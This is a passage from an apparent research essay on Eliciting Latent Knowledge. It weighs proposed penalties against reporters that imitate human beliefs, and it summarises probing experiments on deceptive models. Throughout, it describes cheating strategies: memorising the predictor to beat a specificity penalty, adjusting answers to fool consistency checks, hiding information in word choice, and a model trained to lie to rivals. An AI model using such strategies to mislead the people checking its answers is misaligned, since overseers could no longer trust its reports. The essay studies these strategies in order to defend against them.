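2. Look for a simpler predictor that still works with the reporter, meaning that the reporter's answers about its forecasts seem plausible to a human.
3. Charge the reporter for its own complexity, and for the difference in complexity between the real predictor and the simpler one.

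The reporter receives a large penalty if a much simpler predictor works just as well, because the reporter then explains little about the real predictor. If no simpler predictor works as well, the penalty is only the reporter's own complexity.

A bad reporter can get round this by memorising the predictor. Before answering, it checks whether the predictor looks as expected. If so, it answers as a human simulator would, and otherwise it talks nonsense. It then works with exactly one predictor, which is the best possible score for specificity. A few random spot checks are enough, so the extra computation is small, but the reporter has to store a description of the predictor. If the translator also works with only this predictor, the penalty selects the translator as long as

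K(translator) < K(simulator) + K(predictor)

where K is again description length. In the invented example, the crossing point moves as follows:

| Predictor's description length | Penalty selects the translator if n is below |
|---|---|
| No specificity penalty | 1,000 |
| 50,000 bits | 1,050 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 2,000 |
| 9,000,000 bits | 10,000 |

The specificity penalty helps a great deal when the predictor has a long description. Christiano and colleagues think it has significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they say seems to be the typical case. In that case, the inequality always holds, provided the translator works with only one predictor.

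ARC's counterexample is a predictor that is enormous but simple to describe. A model of low-level physics may have a vast number of variables, all following the same few laws. In the Game of Life, a board of 10¹⁰ by 10¹⁰ has 10²⁰ cells, but the rules take up three sentences. A bad reporter can store such rules with little added complexity. The translator may still need its long table of patterns, and it can't offset that length by shortening the predictor's description, which is already very short.

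The counterexample is less clear for a realistic predictor, which must also represent how things start out. The laws of physics do not imply that there are people in the building, so the predictor's starting probabilities must contain all its information about human psychology, which makes its description long. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this rescues the penalty, though they say the question is not completely settled. A human simulator also contains a great deal of information about how the people in the predictor's world answer questions, so it is as useful as the translator for describing them. Any difference between the two must then come from describing the rest of the predictor. A predictor might also start from something simpler, out of which people evolve.

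Other researchers found a way to cheat that takes far fewer bits. A bad reporter can memorise just the predictor's size and give nonsense answers for any smaller predictor. For a predictor of 10 million bits, storing the size takes only 24 bits. The algorithm's search then finds no smaller predictor that works, and gives the reporter full credit for explaining the predictor, even though the reporter contains almost no information about it. The researchers' remedy is to penalise the number of bits needed to pick out the real predictor from all those that would work. So many predictors have the same size that knowing the size hardly reduces this number, and the cheat no longer helps the reporter. This restores the inequality above, with the human part of the predictor left out, but it does not address the case of a predictor with a short description.

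Two entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest proposed strengthening the penalty in another way, by penalising a reporter if a small modification would make it work with many predictors. Removing the check from a memorising simulator is such a modification, so their penalty would apply to that simulator. In its account of the results, ARC responds with the example of an obfuscated reporter, a program so scrambled that nobody can adapt it to another purpose. Removing the check would then be as hard as training a human simulator from scratch. Scrambling makes the simulator longer, but it is still shorter than the translator if the translator is long enough.

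Christiano and colleagues also suggest shortening the translator itself when the predictor is simple. If the predictor reasons about quarks, the translator could define a diamond as some rare arrangement of quarks that is hard, sparkles, and occurs in the Earth's mantle. Training would then search for an arrangement that fits everything else people know about diamonds. If a few facts are enough to single out diamonds, which they may be, the translator doesn't have to store the arrangement. Everything else it gets right about diamonds is then evidence that the search found the correct one. Combined with the specificity penalty, this could make the predictor and translator together shorter than the predictor and simulator.

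However, the search could just as easily return the human simulator, since what a person would believe about diamonds also fits what people know about them. To prevent this, developers would need a short description of a family of possible translators that excludes the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggest that machine learning might find such a family, but they do not know whether one exists.

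## Possible limits on how complex the translator can get

ARC's argument about length relies on nobody knowing an upper limit on the translator's complexity. Several people have proposed limits, but they measure complexity in different ways, and a limit on one measure need not limit the others.

### Four measures

At least four quantities go by the name of complexity in this debate:

- Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program for the translator, given the predictor. A complexity penalty approximates this.
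- Running time is the number of steps the translator takes to answer a question.
- The number of labels is how many correct answers training needs before every reporter that fits them is a good one.
- Search difficulty is how much computation gradient descent needs to find the translator from its starting parameters.

A translator can be simple to specify and run but hard for gradient descent to find. Suppose a predictor has 100 yes-or-no variables, and the diamond is real exactly when an odd number of the variables in some secret subset are "yes". Specifying the subset takes 100 bits, and counting the "yes" values in it takes at most 100 steps. A little over 100 random labelled examples are usually enough to work out the subset by linear algebra. But gradient descent would probably fail. If the subset has 50 variables, a guess that includes 49 of them and misses one does no better than chance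 on random examples, so its loss is no lower than that of a guess that is mostly wrong.

Length and labels are more closely connected. Suppose there are M candidate reporters and one of them is always right. A standard result in learning theory gives a number of random labels that is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every candidate fitting them all is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases:

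(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

There are roughly 2^1,000,000 reporters of up to a million bits. For these, 69 million labels are enough for a 1% error rate with 99% confidence, and a translator a tenth as long needs about a tenth as many. But however short the translator is, this guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, and the SmartVault's owner cares most about plans that nobody can label.

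### Demski's three levels

Abram Demski argued that ELK would be intractable if translators could take arbitrarily long to compute, as ARC's worst case seemed to allow. Someone would have to show that such translators cannot arise, or ARC would have to settle for a narrower problem. How long a translator must run depends on what counts as the predictor's knowledge, and Demski distinguishes three levels of difficulty.

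At level 3, the hardest, the predictor's activity means everything that anyone could infer from a full record of its computation. If the predictor has computed how a row of dominoes is set up, the reporter must be able to report how they will fall, even if the predictor never computed that. Meeting this standard could require unlimited simulation. Demski sees no danger in a reporter that can report more than the predictor has computed, but takes this as a sign that nobody needs to solve such a hard version of the problem.

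Level 2 includes only what a program could extract from the record with modest effort. Someone who owns a book about a very fast sorting method knows the method in a practical sense, because they can look it up when they need it. Someone who owns an encrypted copy does not. In Demski's provisional definition, a program reads the record and gives two yes-or-no outputs. The first is whether it can decide the question in this situation, and the second is its answer. The predictor has L-knowledge of the answer if the program can decide the question here, is never wrong when it claims to be able to decide, and satisfies

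K + log T < L

where K is the program's length and T is its running time.

The first output lets the program decline to answer when the record doesn't contain the answer. Requiring the program to be right only in the present situation would be too weak, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" would qualify. A similar trick still works for large L, because a program can recognise one particular situation and print a stored answer. The definition also excludes a program that is right only 95% of the time, although Demski mentions that one could relax this.

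Another problem is that the logarithm gives running time very little weight. In base 2, doubling the time adds only 1 to the total. Suppose a 1,000-bit program decrypts the sorting book by trying all 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Its total is a little over 1,128, so the encrypted copy would count as knowledge if L were 1,200. A lower L would exclude it, but also every translator longer than about 1,100 bits, however fast. ARC's examples involve translators of a million bits or more, and an L large enough for them would also admit computations that could never finish in practice. Separate limits on length and time would avoid this.

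Demski's main worry is that a system might know something in a meaningful sense without having L-knowledge of it. This matters most when the system uses the fact against its owner, for instance by launching the vault's contents into space while every sensor reading looks normal. It matters less when the system understands that a burglar has taken the diamond but does nothing because its reward is unaffected. Demski conjectures that if a system's plans rely on a fact, it has L-knowledge of that fact for some fairly low L. If this is true, a reporter limited to L-knowledge could still expose such plans, but Demski has not proved it.

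With a low L, the translator takes little compute to run, but finding it could still be intractable. Level 1 is meant to help with this by requiring the predictor to know what it knows. Someone who is convinced that water consists of tiny demons, but predicts its behaviour exactly as a chemist would, has the chemist's knowledge at level 2, since a slightly different version of them could give the chemist's answers. But they don't know that they have it. Demski suggests that deceiving someone requires knowing that one could have told the truth. A method that reached only level 1 knowledge might therefore eliminate deception, and there might be a limit on how hard it is to find. Demski has no formal definition of level 1, so this is a direction for research more than a proposed limit.

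### A limit that depends on the predictor

Christiano replied that the translator's complexity can grow without limit as predictors get bigger, but perhaps not relative to the predictor. His definition of knowledge, on which a predictor knows a fact only if it uses the fact to lower its loss, includes less than Demski's level 2 but does not require the self-awareness of level 1. Under this definition, Christiano sees some hope that

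translator's complexity ≤ complexity of the part of the predictor that does the work + a term that depends only on the human's model

One way to understand this is that the translator could, at worst, repeat the relevant part of the predictor's computation and then express the result in human terms. If the inequality holds, training the predictor and translator together might not be much harder than training the predictor alone. Christiano hopes that it holds but offers no proof.

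Another researcher objects that the predictor may store the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without ever comparing them. The reporter would then have to compare them to say whether the diamond is inside the vault, and other questions could need much longer calculations. I don't think the diamond is a good example, because anyone who understands the word "inside" knows how to make the comparison, so the human term covers it. The dominoes are a better example, because if the predictor never works out how they fall, neither term obviously covers the simulation that a reporter would need.

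Christiano can answer that the predictor doesn't know how the dominoes fall, so a reporter doesn't have to describe it. He remarks that arguments for the impossibility of ELK very often rely on such murky cases. But the same answer applies to some questions the owner cares about, such as what happens in the vault while a permanent recording hides it. His limit excludes these questions, which makes it easier to believe.

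The ELK report is also less optimistic where Christiano and colleagues compare their approach with interpretability research. They describe the worst cases as those in which identifying human concepts is more complex than the original predictor. This is hard to reconcile with the inequality unless the human term is very large.

The researcher who raised the diamond example proposes a limit for one question at a time. A person breaks the question into smaller ones and keeps dividing those until they can answer each one immediately. The lengths and running times of all the steps then give an upper limit on the complexity of answering the original question. Doing this for every question on a finite list limits the complexity of a reporter that only has to answer those questions honestly.

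This works well for arithmetic and many ordinary facts, but less well for a hidden theft. The question "Is the diamond in the vault?" breaks down into questions about what is where, and when a recording is playing, a person can't answer those from the video, however long they think. The reporter could answer them by looking in the right part of the predictor, but the limit was supposed to establish how complicated it is to find that part.

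### True answers that nobody has yet

Another proposal limits the length of the translator's description. According to Leo Gao, Collin Burns has argued that a list of true answers to questions beyond human ability would be enough to distinguish, inside a given model, what is actually true from what people think is true. If a short list of this kind exists, even if nobody has it, then "the first reporter that gives these answers" is a short description of the faithful translator.

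How short the list can be depends on how many reporters it has to exclude. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the candidates. If the model contains a million features that might represent the truth, 20 well-chosen answers are enough to find the right one. If the candidates are all programs of up to a million bits, it could take about a million answers. The list also serves as a description of the translator it picks out, so a translator that can't be described in fewer than a million bits can't be picked out by a much shorter list. Burns's argument is therefore strongest when there is already some reason to think the model represents truth in one of a fairly small number of ways.

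The answers must also be ones that a human simulator would get wrong. Gao's example, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would be a poor test because mathematicians have long expected it to be true, and a reporter imitating them would say so. Conjectures that experts expected to be true but that turned out false are more useful. Even then, a reporter could answer truthfully about mathematics but simulate people when asked about diamonds.

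Gao finds it plausible that the translator has a short description, but thinks this may be true only in a trivial sense. The solution to any solvable problem can be described about as briefly as the problem itself, by adding "search until you find a solution". Carrying out that search can take an enormous amount of computation, and the same solution could be very complicated when written as a neural network. Gao imagines a person in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule to forecast a video. The person may understand that they should report what is really happening, but they still have to work it out from the molecules.

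### A glider in one sentence

A few facts can describe a concept, just as a list of answers can. ARC, for example, suggests defining diamonds as rare, hard and sparkly. A cleaner example is the glider in the Game of Life, which is the smallest pattern, with at least one live cell, that reappears one cell diagonally away after four steps.

Unlike ARC's table of cell patterns, this definition doesn't mention which cells are alive. It also works if the predictor lists its cells in a scrambled order. With 10²⁰ cells, recording where each one belongs would take about 66 bits per cell. But to apply the rules, the predictor must already keep track of which cells are neighbours. Two cells that share a side have four neighbours in common, while two that touch only at a corner have two, so a short program can use this difference to reconstruct the grid. Naming one reference cell then takes 67 bits,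 and specifying the board's orientation takes 3 more.

The definition still leaves the work of finding the pattern. A program can try every arrangement of live and dead cells in a small box and run each for four steps. A 3 by 3 box has 2⁹ = 512 arrangements. Sixteen of them meet the condition, and all sixteen are the same glider at different stages and heading in different directions. For larger objects, an equally short definition can require a much longer search:

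| Box | Bits to write the pattern out | Patterns to try | Time at a billion patterns per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 9 | 512 | Half a microsecond |
| 5 by 5 | 25 | 34 million | 0.03 seconds |
| 7 by 7 | 49 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 days |
| 13 by 13 | 169 | 7.5 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.4 × 10³⁴ years |

This is a problem for a penalty on length alone. Suppose the definition and the search program together take 300 bits. Writing out the pattern of an irregular object in a 13 by 13 box takes only 169 bits, so the penalty favours a reporter that stores the pattern. In an 18 by 18 box the pattern takes 324 bits, so the penalty favours the reporter that searches, but that reporter would have to try 2³²⁴ patterns and would never answer. With these numbers, the penalty starts to favour the definition only at sizes well beyond those where trying every pattern is feasible.

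Demski's total of K + log T treats the two reporters more sensibly. Trying 2ⁿ patterns adds n to the logarithm of the running time, and writing out an n-bit pattern adds n to the program's length. So blind search never gives a lower total than storing the answer. A short definition lowers the total only if there is a quicker way to find the pattern it describes, such as building it cell by cell and abandoning each attempt as soon as it can't work.

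The reporter would not have to repeat the search for every question. Christiano and colleagues note that it could do a very long computation before it sees any situation and then keep the result. They consider a reporter that contains the facts about diamonds, in effect describing a learning algorithm, and one with gaps that training fills with whatever makes its answers seem consistent to the overseer. Either way, a 13 by 13 pattern takes only 169 bits to store once found, and checking a board for it is fast. The difficulty is then entirely in the search, and neither the length of the definition nor the running time of the finished translator measures that difficulty.

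For the SmartVault, this means a short definition of "diamond" would undermine the claim that the translator must be long, but might not change what training finds. Gradient descent doesn't try programs in order of length. If it can't find the pattern that the definition describes, it may settle on a human simulator that is longer but much easier to find.

### Methods that never look inside the predictor

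Gao has also argued that a method cannot find the translator in the worst case if it chooses between reporters without using the predictor's internals. In this argument, training first eliminates every reporter that contradicts the labels, then chooses among the rest by some fixed preference, such as one for short programs.

The four-state predictor from earlier shows how this can fail. A recording plays in both states 3 and 4, but the diamond is in the vault in state 3 and gone in state 4. Suppose a second predictor has the meanings of these two states swapped. Both predictors forecast the same videos, and people can label only states 1 and 2, which mean the same in both. The made-up map m, which was wrong about the first predictor, is the faithful translator for the second. A method that uses only the labels and the reporter's own structure will choose the same reporter both times, so it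 must be wrong about at least one of the predictors.

Someone objected to this argument that a reporter trained on one predictor would normally produce nonsense when attached to another. That is true of most pairs, and training would expose the nonsense because the answers would contradict the labels. But under the worst-case standard, the argument needs only one pair of predictors that look alike on every labelled episode.

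A limit on the translator's complexity makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. Without a limit, there are infinitely many possible reporters, and any preference that assigns them probabilities must give almost no probability to sufficiently complex ones. A limit leaves finitely many, so the preference need not penalise complexity at all, but it must still favour either c or m.

The two predictors do differ in how their states change. When a thief takes the diamond during a recording, the first predictor goes from state 3 to state 4, and the second from 4 to 3. A method that examined these changes could distinguish the predictors if it had a way to identify which change was the theft. ARC's penalty for reporters that work with many predictors at least takes the predictor into account. So do proposals that make the reporter rely on a small, fixed set of the predictor's activations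 for each question. The rationale for these proposals is that in a simulation like the Game of Life, the facts about a place are stored in the cells at that place.

The Alignment Research Center answered these proposals with a predictor that has no such local structure. It keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language, and where it stores a claim depends on which other claims it has recorded and in what order, so no fixed set of activations contains the fact about the diamond. A faithful translator would have to search the list for each video, which adds to its running time even if the rule for reading a claim is short.

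A later strategy uses the predictor's internals without translating them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using episodes without tampering to find the normal reason why the forecast shows the diamond staying in the vault, then testing whether the same reason explains the forecast in a new case. In a simple earlier example from Christiano and colleagues, one neuron represents the diamond being in the room at ten minutes, another represents it being there at eleven, and a large weight connecting them explains why the diamond usually stays put. A theft hidden by a recording would produce the same picture for a different reason. The owner would learn that something was wrong without a program that locates diamonds in the predictor, so the length of that program would no longer matter. But someone would have to define what counts as a reason and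 find the right one in a very large network, and in 2021 Christiano and colleagues said they had no good answer to the first problem.

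## Whether simulating the human is cheap

In its argument about complexity, ARC compares a translator of unknown complexity with a human simulator of fixed complexity. The simulator's complexity could still be large, because a reporter that imitates people has to acquire a model of human thinking and run it on every video.

### Building a model of people or borrowing one

A predictor that forecasts videos with people in them already needs a good model of how people behave. A reporter can reuse that model instead of learning a separate one, and Christiano and colleagues consider this almost inevitable if developers train the two together.

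In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up to Christiano's early work on the problem, the imitating reporter takes few bits to specify because it only searches the predictor's conclusions for what a human would say in reply to the question. It can treat the question as a string of characters. An honest reporter has to connect the words to facts in the predictor's model, which takes many more bits.

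ARC's counterexamples nevertheless use a simulator that builds its own model of people instead of borrowing the predictor's. If a training method makes borrowing impossible, the reporter can still build a model, and that model may be shorter than the translator. A method that rules out building has to rely on something other than simplicity, and it will probably rule out borrowing too, since the two simulators behave alike in most other respects. Building also makes the counterexample more general, because the predictor need not know anything about people.

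That is a good reason for a theorist to study the simulator that builds its own model of people, but it does not make this simulator the more likely outcome. A large network trained on human text or video has already learned a model of people, and a reporter attached to it would gain little from building another.

The predictor's model of people might also make honest translation simpler. To predict what people say, the predictor needs a lot of information about what words mean, and a translator could reuse it. The follow-up calls it very plausible that this closes the gap, but describes two cases where it would not. If the predictor models people as neurons, the meanings of words are hard to extract. If it models human reasoning at a higher level, it includes human mistakes, and the simplest way to reuse the model is to copy the mistakes along with the meanings, which would produce a translator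 that behaves just like the simulator.

Christiano's method for offsetting the bits that translation requires, described earlier, left the honest reporter and the imitator tied at N + 1,000 bits. To break the tie, he proposed making the labels harder to imitate. Most would come from people answering directly, but a slower process, with more recordings and AI assistance, would correct some of their mistakes. A reporter that imitates the direct answers gets the corrected episodes wrong. Suppose imitating the slower process takes 2,000 bits instead of 1,000, because that process includes AI systems as large as the reporter's own network. The best imitator then needs N + 2,000 bits, while the honest reporter still needs N + 1,000. Christiano called the assumptions behind these figures somewhat heroic.

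The follow-up found a more basic problem. The honest reporter makes up for its complexity only because training fills in the predictor's facts about people so that their answers agree with the honest ones. One version requires the answers to agree on every input that the simulated people ought to understand. Training can then fill in people who understand nothing, so the requirement never applies. It can also fill in people who never do complicated things, such as choosing to live for a million years, so that it doesn't have to specify how they would behave if they did. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* says the possibility of people who understand nothing seems fatal to the approach.

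AI assistance makes imitation harder more generally, because the simulator has to imitate people who have learned all they can from AI assistants. Such a simulator might be too slow or too complex to beat the translator, or it might answer every question correctly. The Alignment Research Center grants both possibilities but says that showing either one would require a new argument.

### How much inference a simulator needs

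A complexity penalty ignores running time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider a speed penalty, which grows with the amount of computation the reporter uses. To answer even one question, a simulator has to work out how a person would interpret the whole video, whereas a translator may only have to look something up.

Nobody could do this inference exactly. The most direct method lists every combination of values in the human's Bayes net and adds up the probabilities of those that fit the video. Forty yes-or-no variables have about a trillion combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods use the structure of a particular net, but no known method is fast for every net.

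However, the simulator doesn't need to be exact, because it only has to do as well as the predictor. If the training episodes involve only easy inference, the simulator's running time depends only on the human's net, while the translator's may grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, answering almost any question might require looking at many of them. In their Game of Life example, a translator has to check every cell of a pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The work of simulating the humans grows more slowly, because they see coarser counts as the patterns grow.

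But the translator starts from the results of the predictor's inference, and this advantage may also grow with the predictor. A speed penalty could therefore work if the training episodes were hard to interpret from the video but easy for someone who knew what had happened. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out such a dataset, and say that this counterexample leaves much more hope than their earlier ones. They have no general method for writing the episodes and would rely on highly skilled labellers.

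Developers might be able to recover a translator even if honesty is not the fastest policy. A reporter under pressure to save time might read the predictor's variables wherever that is quicker and imitate people elsewhere. It would then contain a translator mixed with other tricks. Developers could have people, with AI help, try to match the labels with as little computation as possible, and search for the information that helps them most. If a translator is part of the best strategy, the search should find one in a form that people can use on its own. Christiano and colleagues put the chance of improving the penalties enough for this to work at under 50%. Finding tricks in a form people can use may also take more resources than having a network learn them directly.

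### Charging for late variables

A simulator needs the forecast video, which the predictor computes last, while a translator can use the variables for the diamond itself, which come earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, and penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them. The penalty must also include the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

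Suppose a thief steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips long after the thief has left. An honest reporter can output that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. A simulator must first determine whether the video reveals the theft.

In the counterexample, a more careful robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the camera is compromised, the predictor can work out what people will believe, but not yet what will happen to the diamond. A bad reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds a good argument that either the diamond will stay or people will think it has.

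This shortcut pays only if it sometimes saves time in training while giving the right answer. It does so when somebody compromises the camera and then leaves without the diamond. People watching the video will say that the diamond is there, and they will be right. The following times are invented, for a video of 60 minutes in which computation is proportional to the number of minutes the predictor has simulated:

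| Episode | Translator answers at | Simulator that waits for the video | Reporter with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft at minute 30, screen rips at minute 50 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Camera compromised at minute 10, thief gives up at minute 30 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Camera compromised at minute 10, theft at minute 30 | 30 | 60 | 10, wrongly |

If the first two rows are equally common in training and the third never occurs with a correct label, the shortcut reduces the average from 30 minutes to 20. The penalty eliminates the simulator that waits for the whole video, but the reporter that replaces it reports some thefts correctly and is wrong about the best-prepared ones.

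Entrants in ARC's contest proposed penalizing a reporter for how many activations it uses instead of how late they occur. The robber counterexample applies here too, because predicting what people will believe may take fewer activations than determining what is true. Another idea was to give many reporters different random subsets of the activations, in the hope that some subsets would allow translation but not simulation. But if a simulator needs far fewer activations than a translator, almost any subset big enough for translation will also allow simulation.

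### Checking answers against each other

A simulator processes one video at a time, and its answers about different videos need not be consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues hope to exploit this by penalising reporters whose answers form suspicious patterns. They compare this approach to the result in complexity theory that a questioner can verify far more by questioning two witnesses who cannot communicate than by questioning one. If a reporter has no information about which other videos its answers must be consistent with, answering honestly may take the least computation.

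Their worked example starts with a robber who will take the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. On average the system has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. X is some innocent-looking property of the system's actions, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory, which in fact helps to corrupt the camera. People can notice X but don't know what it does. Writing P for the human's probabilities and P′ for the predictor's, as before:

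P(tampering | X) = 1%, so P(looks safe | X) ≈ 2%

P′(tampering | X) = 49%, so P′(looks safe | X) ≈ 50%

The simulator takes the forecast video from the predictor and interprets it as a human would. When the diamond looks safe, a human considers tampering and a successful defence about equally likely. Over many episodes with X, the simulator therefore reports tampering with probability

P(tampering | X, looks safe) × P′(looks safe | X) ≈ 50% × 50% = 25%

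and reports a safe diamond just as often. It hardly ever reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video.

| Given X | Faithful translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

(Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for both under the simulator, but that is the figure among episodes that look safe, which are half of the total.)

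The simulator's answers imply that tampering and a safe diamond almost exclude each other, though nothing in the building causes this. The two might really be dependent, for example if the SmartVault only has the resources for one of them. But whenever the predictor's estimate of how often X makes the diamond look safe is higher than people's, the simulator's anticorrelation will be stronger than the translator's. If people overestimate how often it will look safe, the bias goes the other way. Developers can run the reporter on many inputs to find out which case applies, then penalise correlations in the suspicious direction. The false reports of safety matter more to the owner, since the simulator reports a safe diamond 25 times as often as it should.

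A reporter can cheat on this check:

1. Start with the human simulator's answers.
2. Look for a property X of the current input, and two other properties whose simulated answers will be suspiciously correlated given X.
3. Adjust the answers to push the correlation the other way, without changing what they imply about the video.
4. Repeat for enough combinations to lower the total penalty.

Most of this depends only on the human's model, so it takes negligible computation compared with a large enough predictor. The exception is finding out which way people are wrong about X, which seems to require running the predictor on several inputs. Christiano and colleagues avoid this by using an intermediate model instead. If the human's net has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor size 10¹² × N. If running time is proportional to size, a thousand runs of the intermediate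 model take time proportional to 2,000 × N, which is one five-hundred-millionth of the time for one run of the predictor. The intermediate model needs to capture only that the diamond looks safe more often after X than people expect, not how X corrupts the camera.

The cheat might appear more consistent than the truth, since it can overcorrect. Christiano and colleagues suspect that every consistency check has some cheating strategy, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They say their argument is far from conclusive, and that under some check honest translation may need much less computation than cheating. They have only sketched this cheat, and say a careful evaluation would require specifying both the check and the cheat precisely.

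### Answers that vary for the wrong reason

Rewarding reporters for varied answers does not rule out simulation, because a simulator can vary its answers too. The Alignment Research Center describes one that randomly picks a history humans would find plausible, using the predictor's state as the seed. Any activations will do as a seed, so the random choice adds almost nothing to the simulator's length or running time.

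The reward can even favour this reporter over an honest one. Suppose the reward is the entropy of the answers, and a hidden theft has occurred in 1% of episodes where the video looks safe. In these episodes, the honest reporter says "gone" 1% of the time and scores H(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits. If people think a hidden theft is ten times as likely as it is, the random reporter says "gone" 10% of the time and scores H(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits, although its answers carry no information about the diamond.

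Many contest entrants proposed rewarding useful variation instead. They would train a second AI system to reconstruct the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the reconstruction succeeds. Answers picked by a random seed are hard to decode, so they would get little reward. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people are unsure about. Restricting the wording and requiring consistency makes this harder. ARC replied that the reporter can use details that nothing else constrains, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could avoid such questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the video leaves many details open, including whether tampering occurred. ARC considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could exploit these details efficiently, and gave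 prizes to proposals that failed only if it held.

A related proposal would make honest translation useful to the predictor. The predictor would translate its state into human terms, pass the translation to an AI system that reasons well within the human's model, and use that system's output. A human simulator's description would not help, because the predictor has already done all the work behind it. But a false description might get more useful work out of the AI system than an honest one. The predictor could describe an imaginary room with a computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs, and make the next event depend on the computer's output. The AI system would then spend its effort on that calculation.

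### The cost of changing over

Even a simple simulator of the human would add complexity to a reporter that is already honest. Several prize-winners proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each. For a very simple predictor, the faithful translator may be the shortest reporter. If each new predictor differs little from the one before, a small update keeps the translator accurate, while switching to simulation would mean adding a whole model of human thinking at once. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest.

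ARC objects that predictors may not change gradually. A predictor of the Game of Life that works with gliders might begin to track individual cells as well, and average the two forecasts. At first the cell-based forecast hardly affects the average, but translating it still requires a complete translator, and a human simulator may be shorter. The result could be a reporter that translates knowledge stored in one form and answers as a human would about the rest. This depends on whether useful intermediate stages exist. In its counterexample, ARC assumes that they don't, or that the predictor gains too little from them.

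### Whether students copy their teachers' mistakes

Experiments can show how often training leads to imitation when the labels contain mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a well-known 2023 series on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers fine-tuned a strong model on a weaker model's answers and checked whether it could do better than its teacher. A GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. For example, if a teacher scores 60% and the student would score 90% with correct labels, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

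So a student does not always copy its labels, even when copying would lower its loss, but it does copy some mistakes. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), students inherit the errors they can represent and may filter out the rest. Some explanations for why students do not copy every error also depend on training stopping before they have fully learned the teacher's errors. Neither point is very reassuring for ELK, because a more capable reporter can represent more of its labellers' errors and longer training gives it more time to learn them. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak teachers still do worse than those trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can do much more damage when the inputs change.

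A strong language model also has little practice at predicting the mistakes of a much smaller model, but it has learned from an enormous amount of text containing human mistakes. It may therefore copy human errors more easily than the errors in these experiments.

Another line of work from 2023 used "quirky" language models, which researchers had trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the main finding was that linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, could recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong.

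### A probe that could mean two things

The probes still have to learn from labels, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tests what they learn when the labels fit two possible targets. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give the ally the true bit and the rival the opposite, using a letter code that changes on every trial. For allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could have learned either.

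Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with bit 1 gets a higher score than one with bit 0. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe has the order backwards. One model, Gemma-2-9B, had learned through reinforcement learning to deceive rivals, and did so on every test trial. At the model's final layer, probes trained only on allies scored an average of 0.006 on rivals over three training runs, because they had learned the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

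Coinciding labels did not always produce the wrong probe. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on them. In another test, two probes were both perfect on allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Like the two reporters in the SmartVault, these probes had the same score in training, and their performance on allies did not show which one would fail on rivals.

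The layer a probe reads also mattered. In the cases Jayabahu plotted where an ally-only probe was backwards at the final layer, probes at some earlier layers had scored 1.000. This fits the idea behind the downstream penalty, that the truth is available before the model determines its output. But the prompt states the bit outright, so the early layers may just contain a copy of it. Jayabahu also tried versions in which the model had to infer the bit, but none of the models tested on them deceived reliably.

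The successful probes needed true labels for the rival trials, and they had about twice as many examples. The SmartVault's owner has no such labels for the plans that matter.

### When something else stands out more than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that need no labels for the hard cases. Some look for structure in the model's activations, such as a direction that separates statements from their negations. Others train a probe on easy statements (comparisons of numbers, in this paper) and apply it to harder ones.

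One test gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. In the prompt, a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. A method could pick out either the correct solution or the endorsed one, which resembles the choice between truth and human belief. In other versions, the randomly chosen solution instead had extra punctuation or a different tense. The methods performed worse with the features that stood out most to the model. On a set of public statements, most methods found the speaker's political leaning more readily than factual accuracy, even when the question in the prompt was about accuracy. Combining methods helped a little, but no technique was reliable.

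These probes went wrong because another feature was easier to find than truth, even though there were no bad labels in their training. A reporter can therefore end up tracking what somebody believes even when nobody has rewarded it for that.

### Training on a description of the evaluator

If labels reflect the limits of whoever gives them, developers could tell the model about those limits. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. When they deploy the model, they describe a better evaluator than any described in training.

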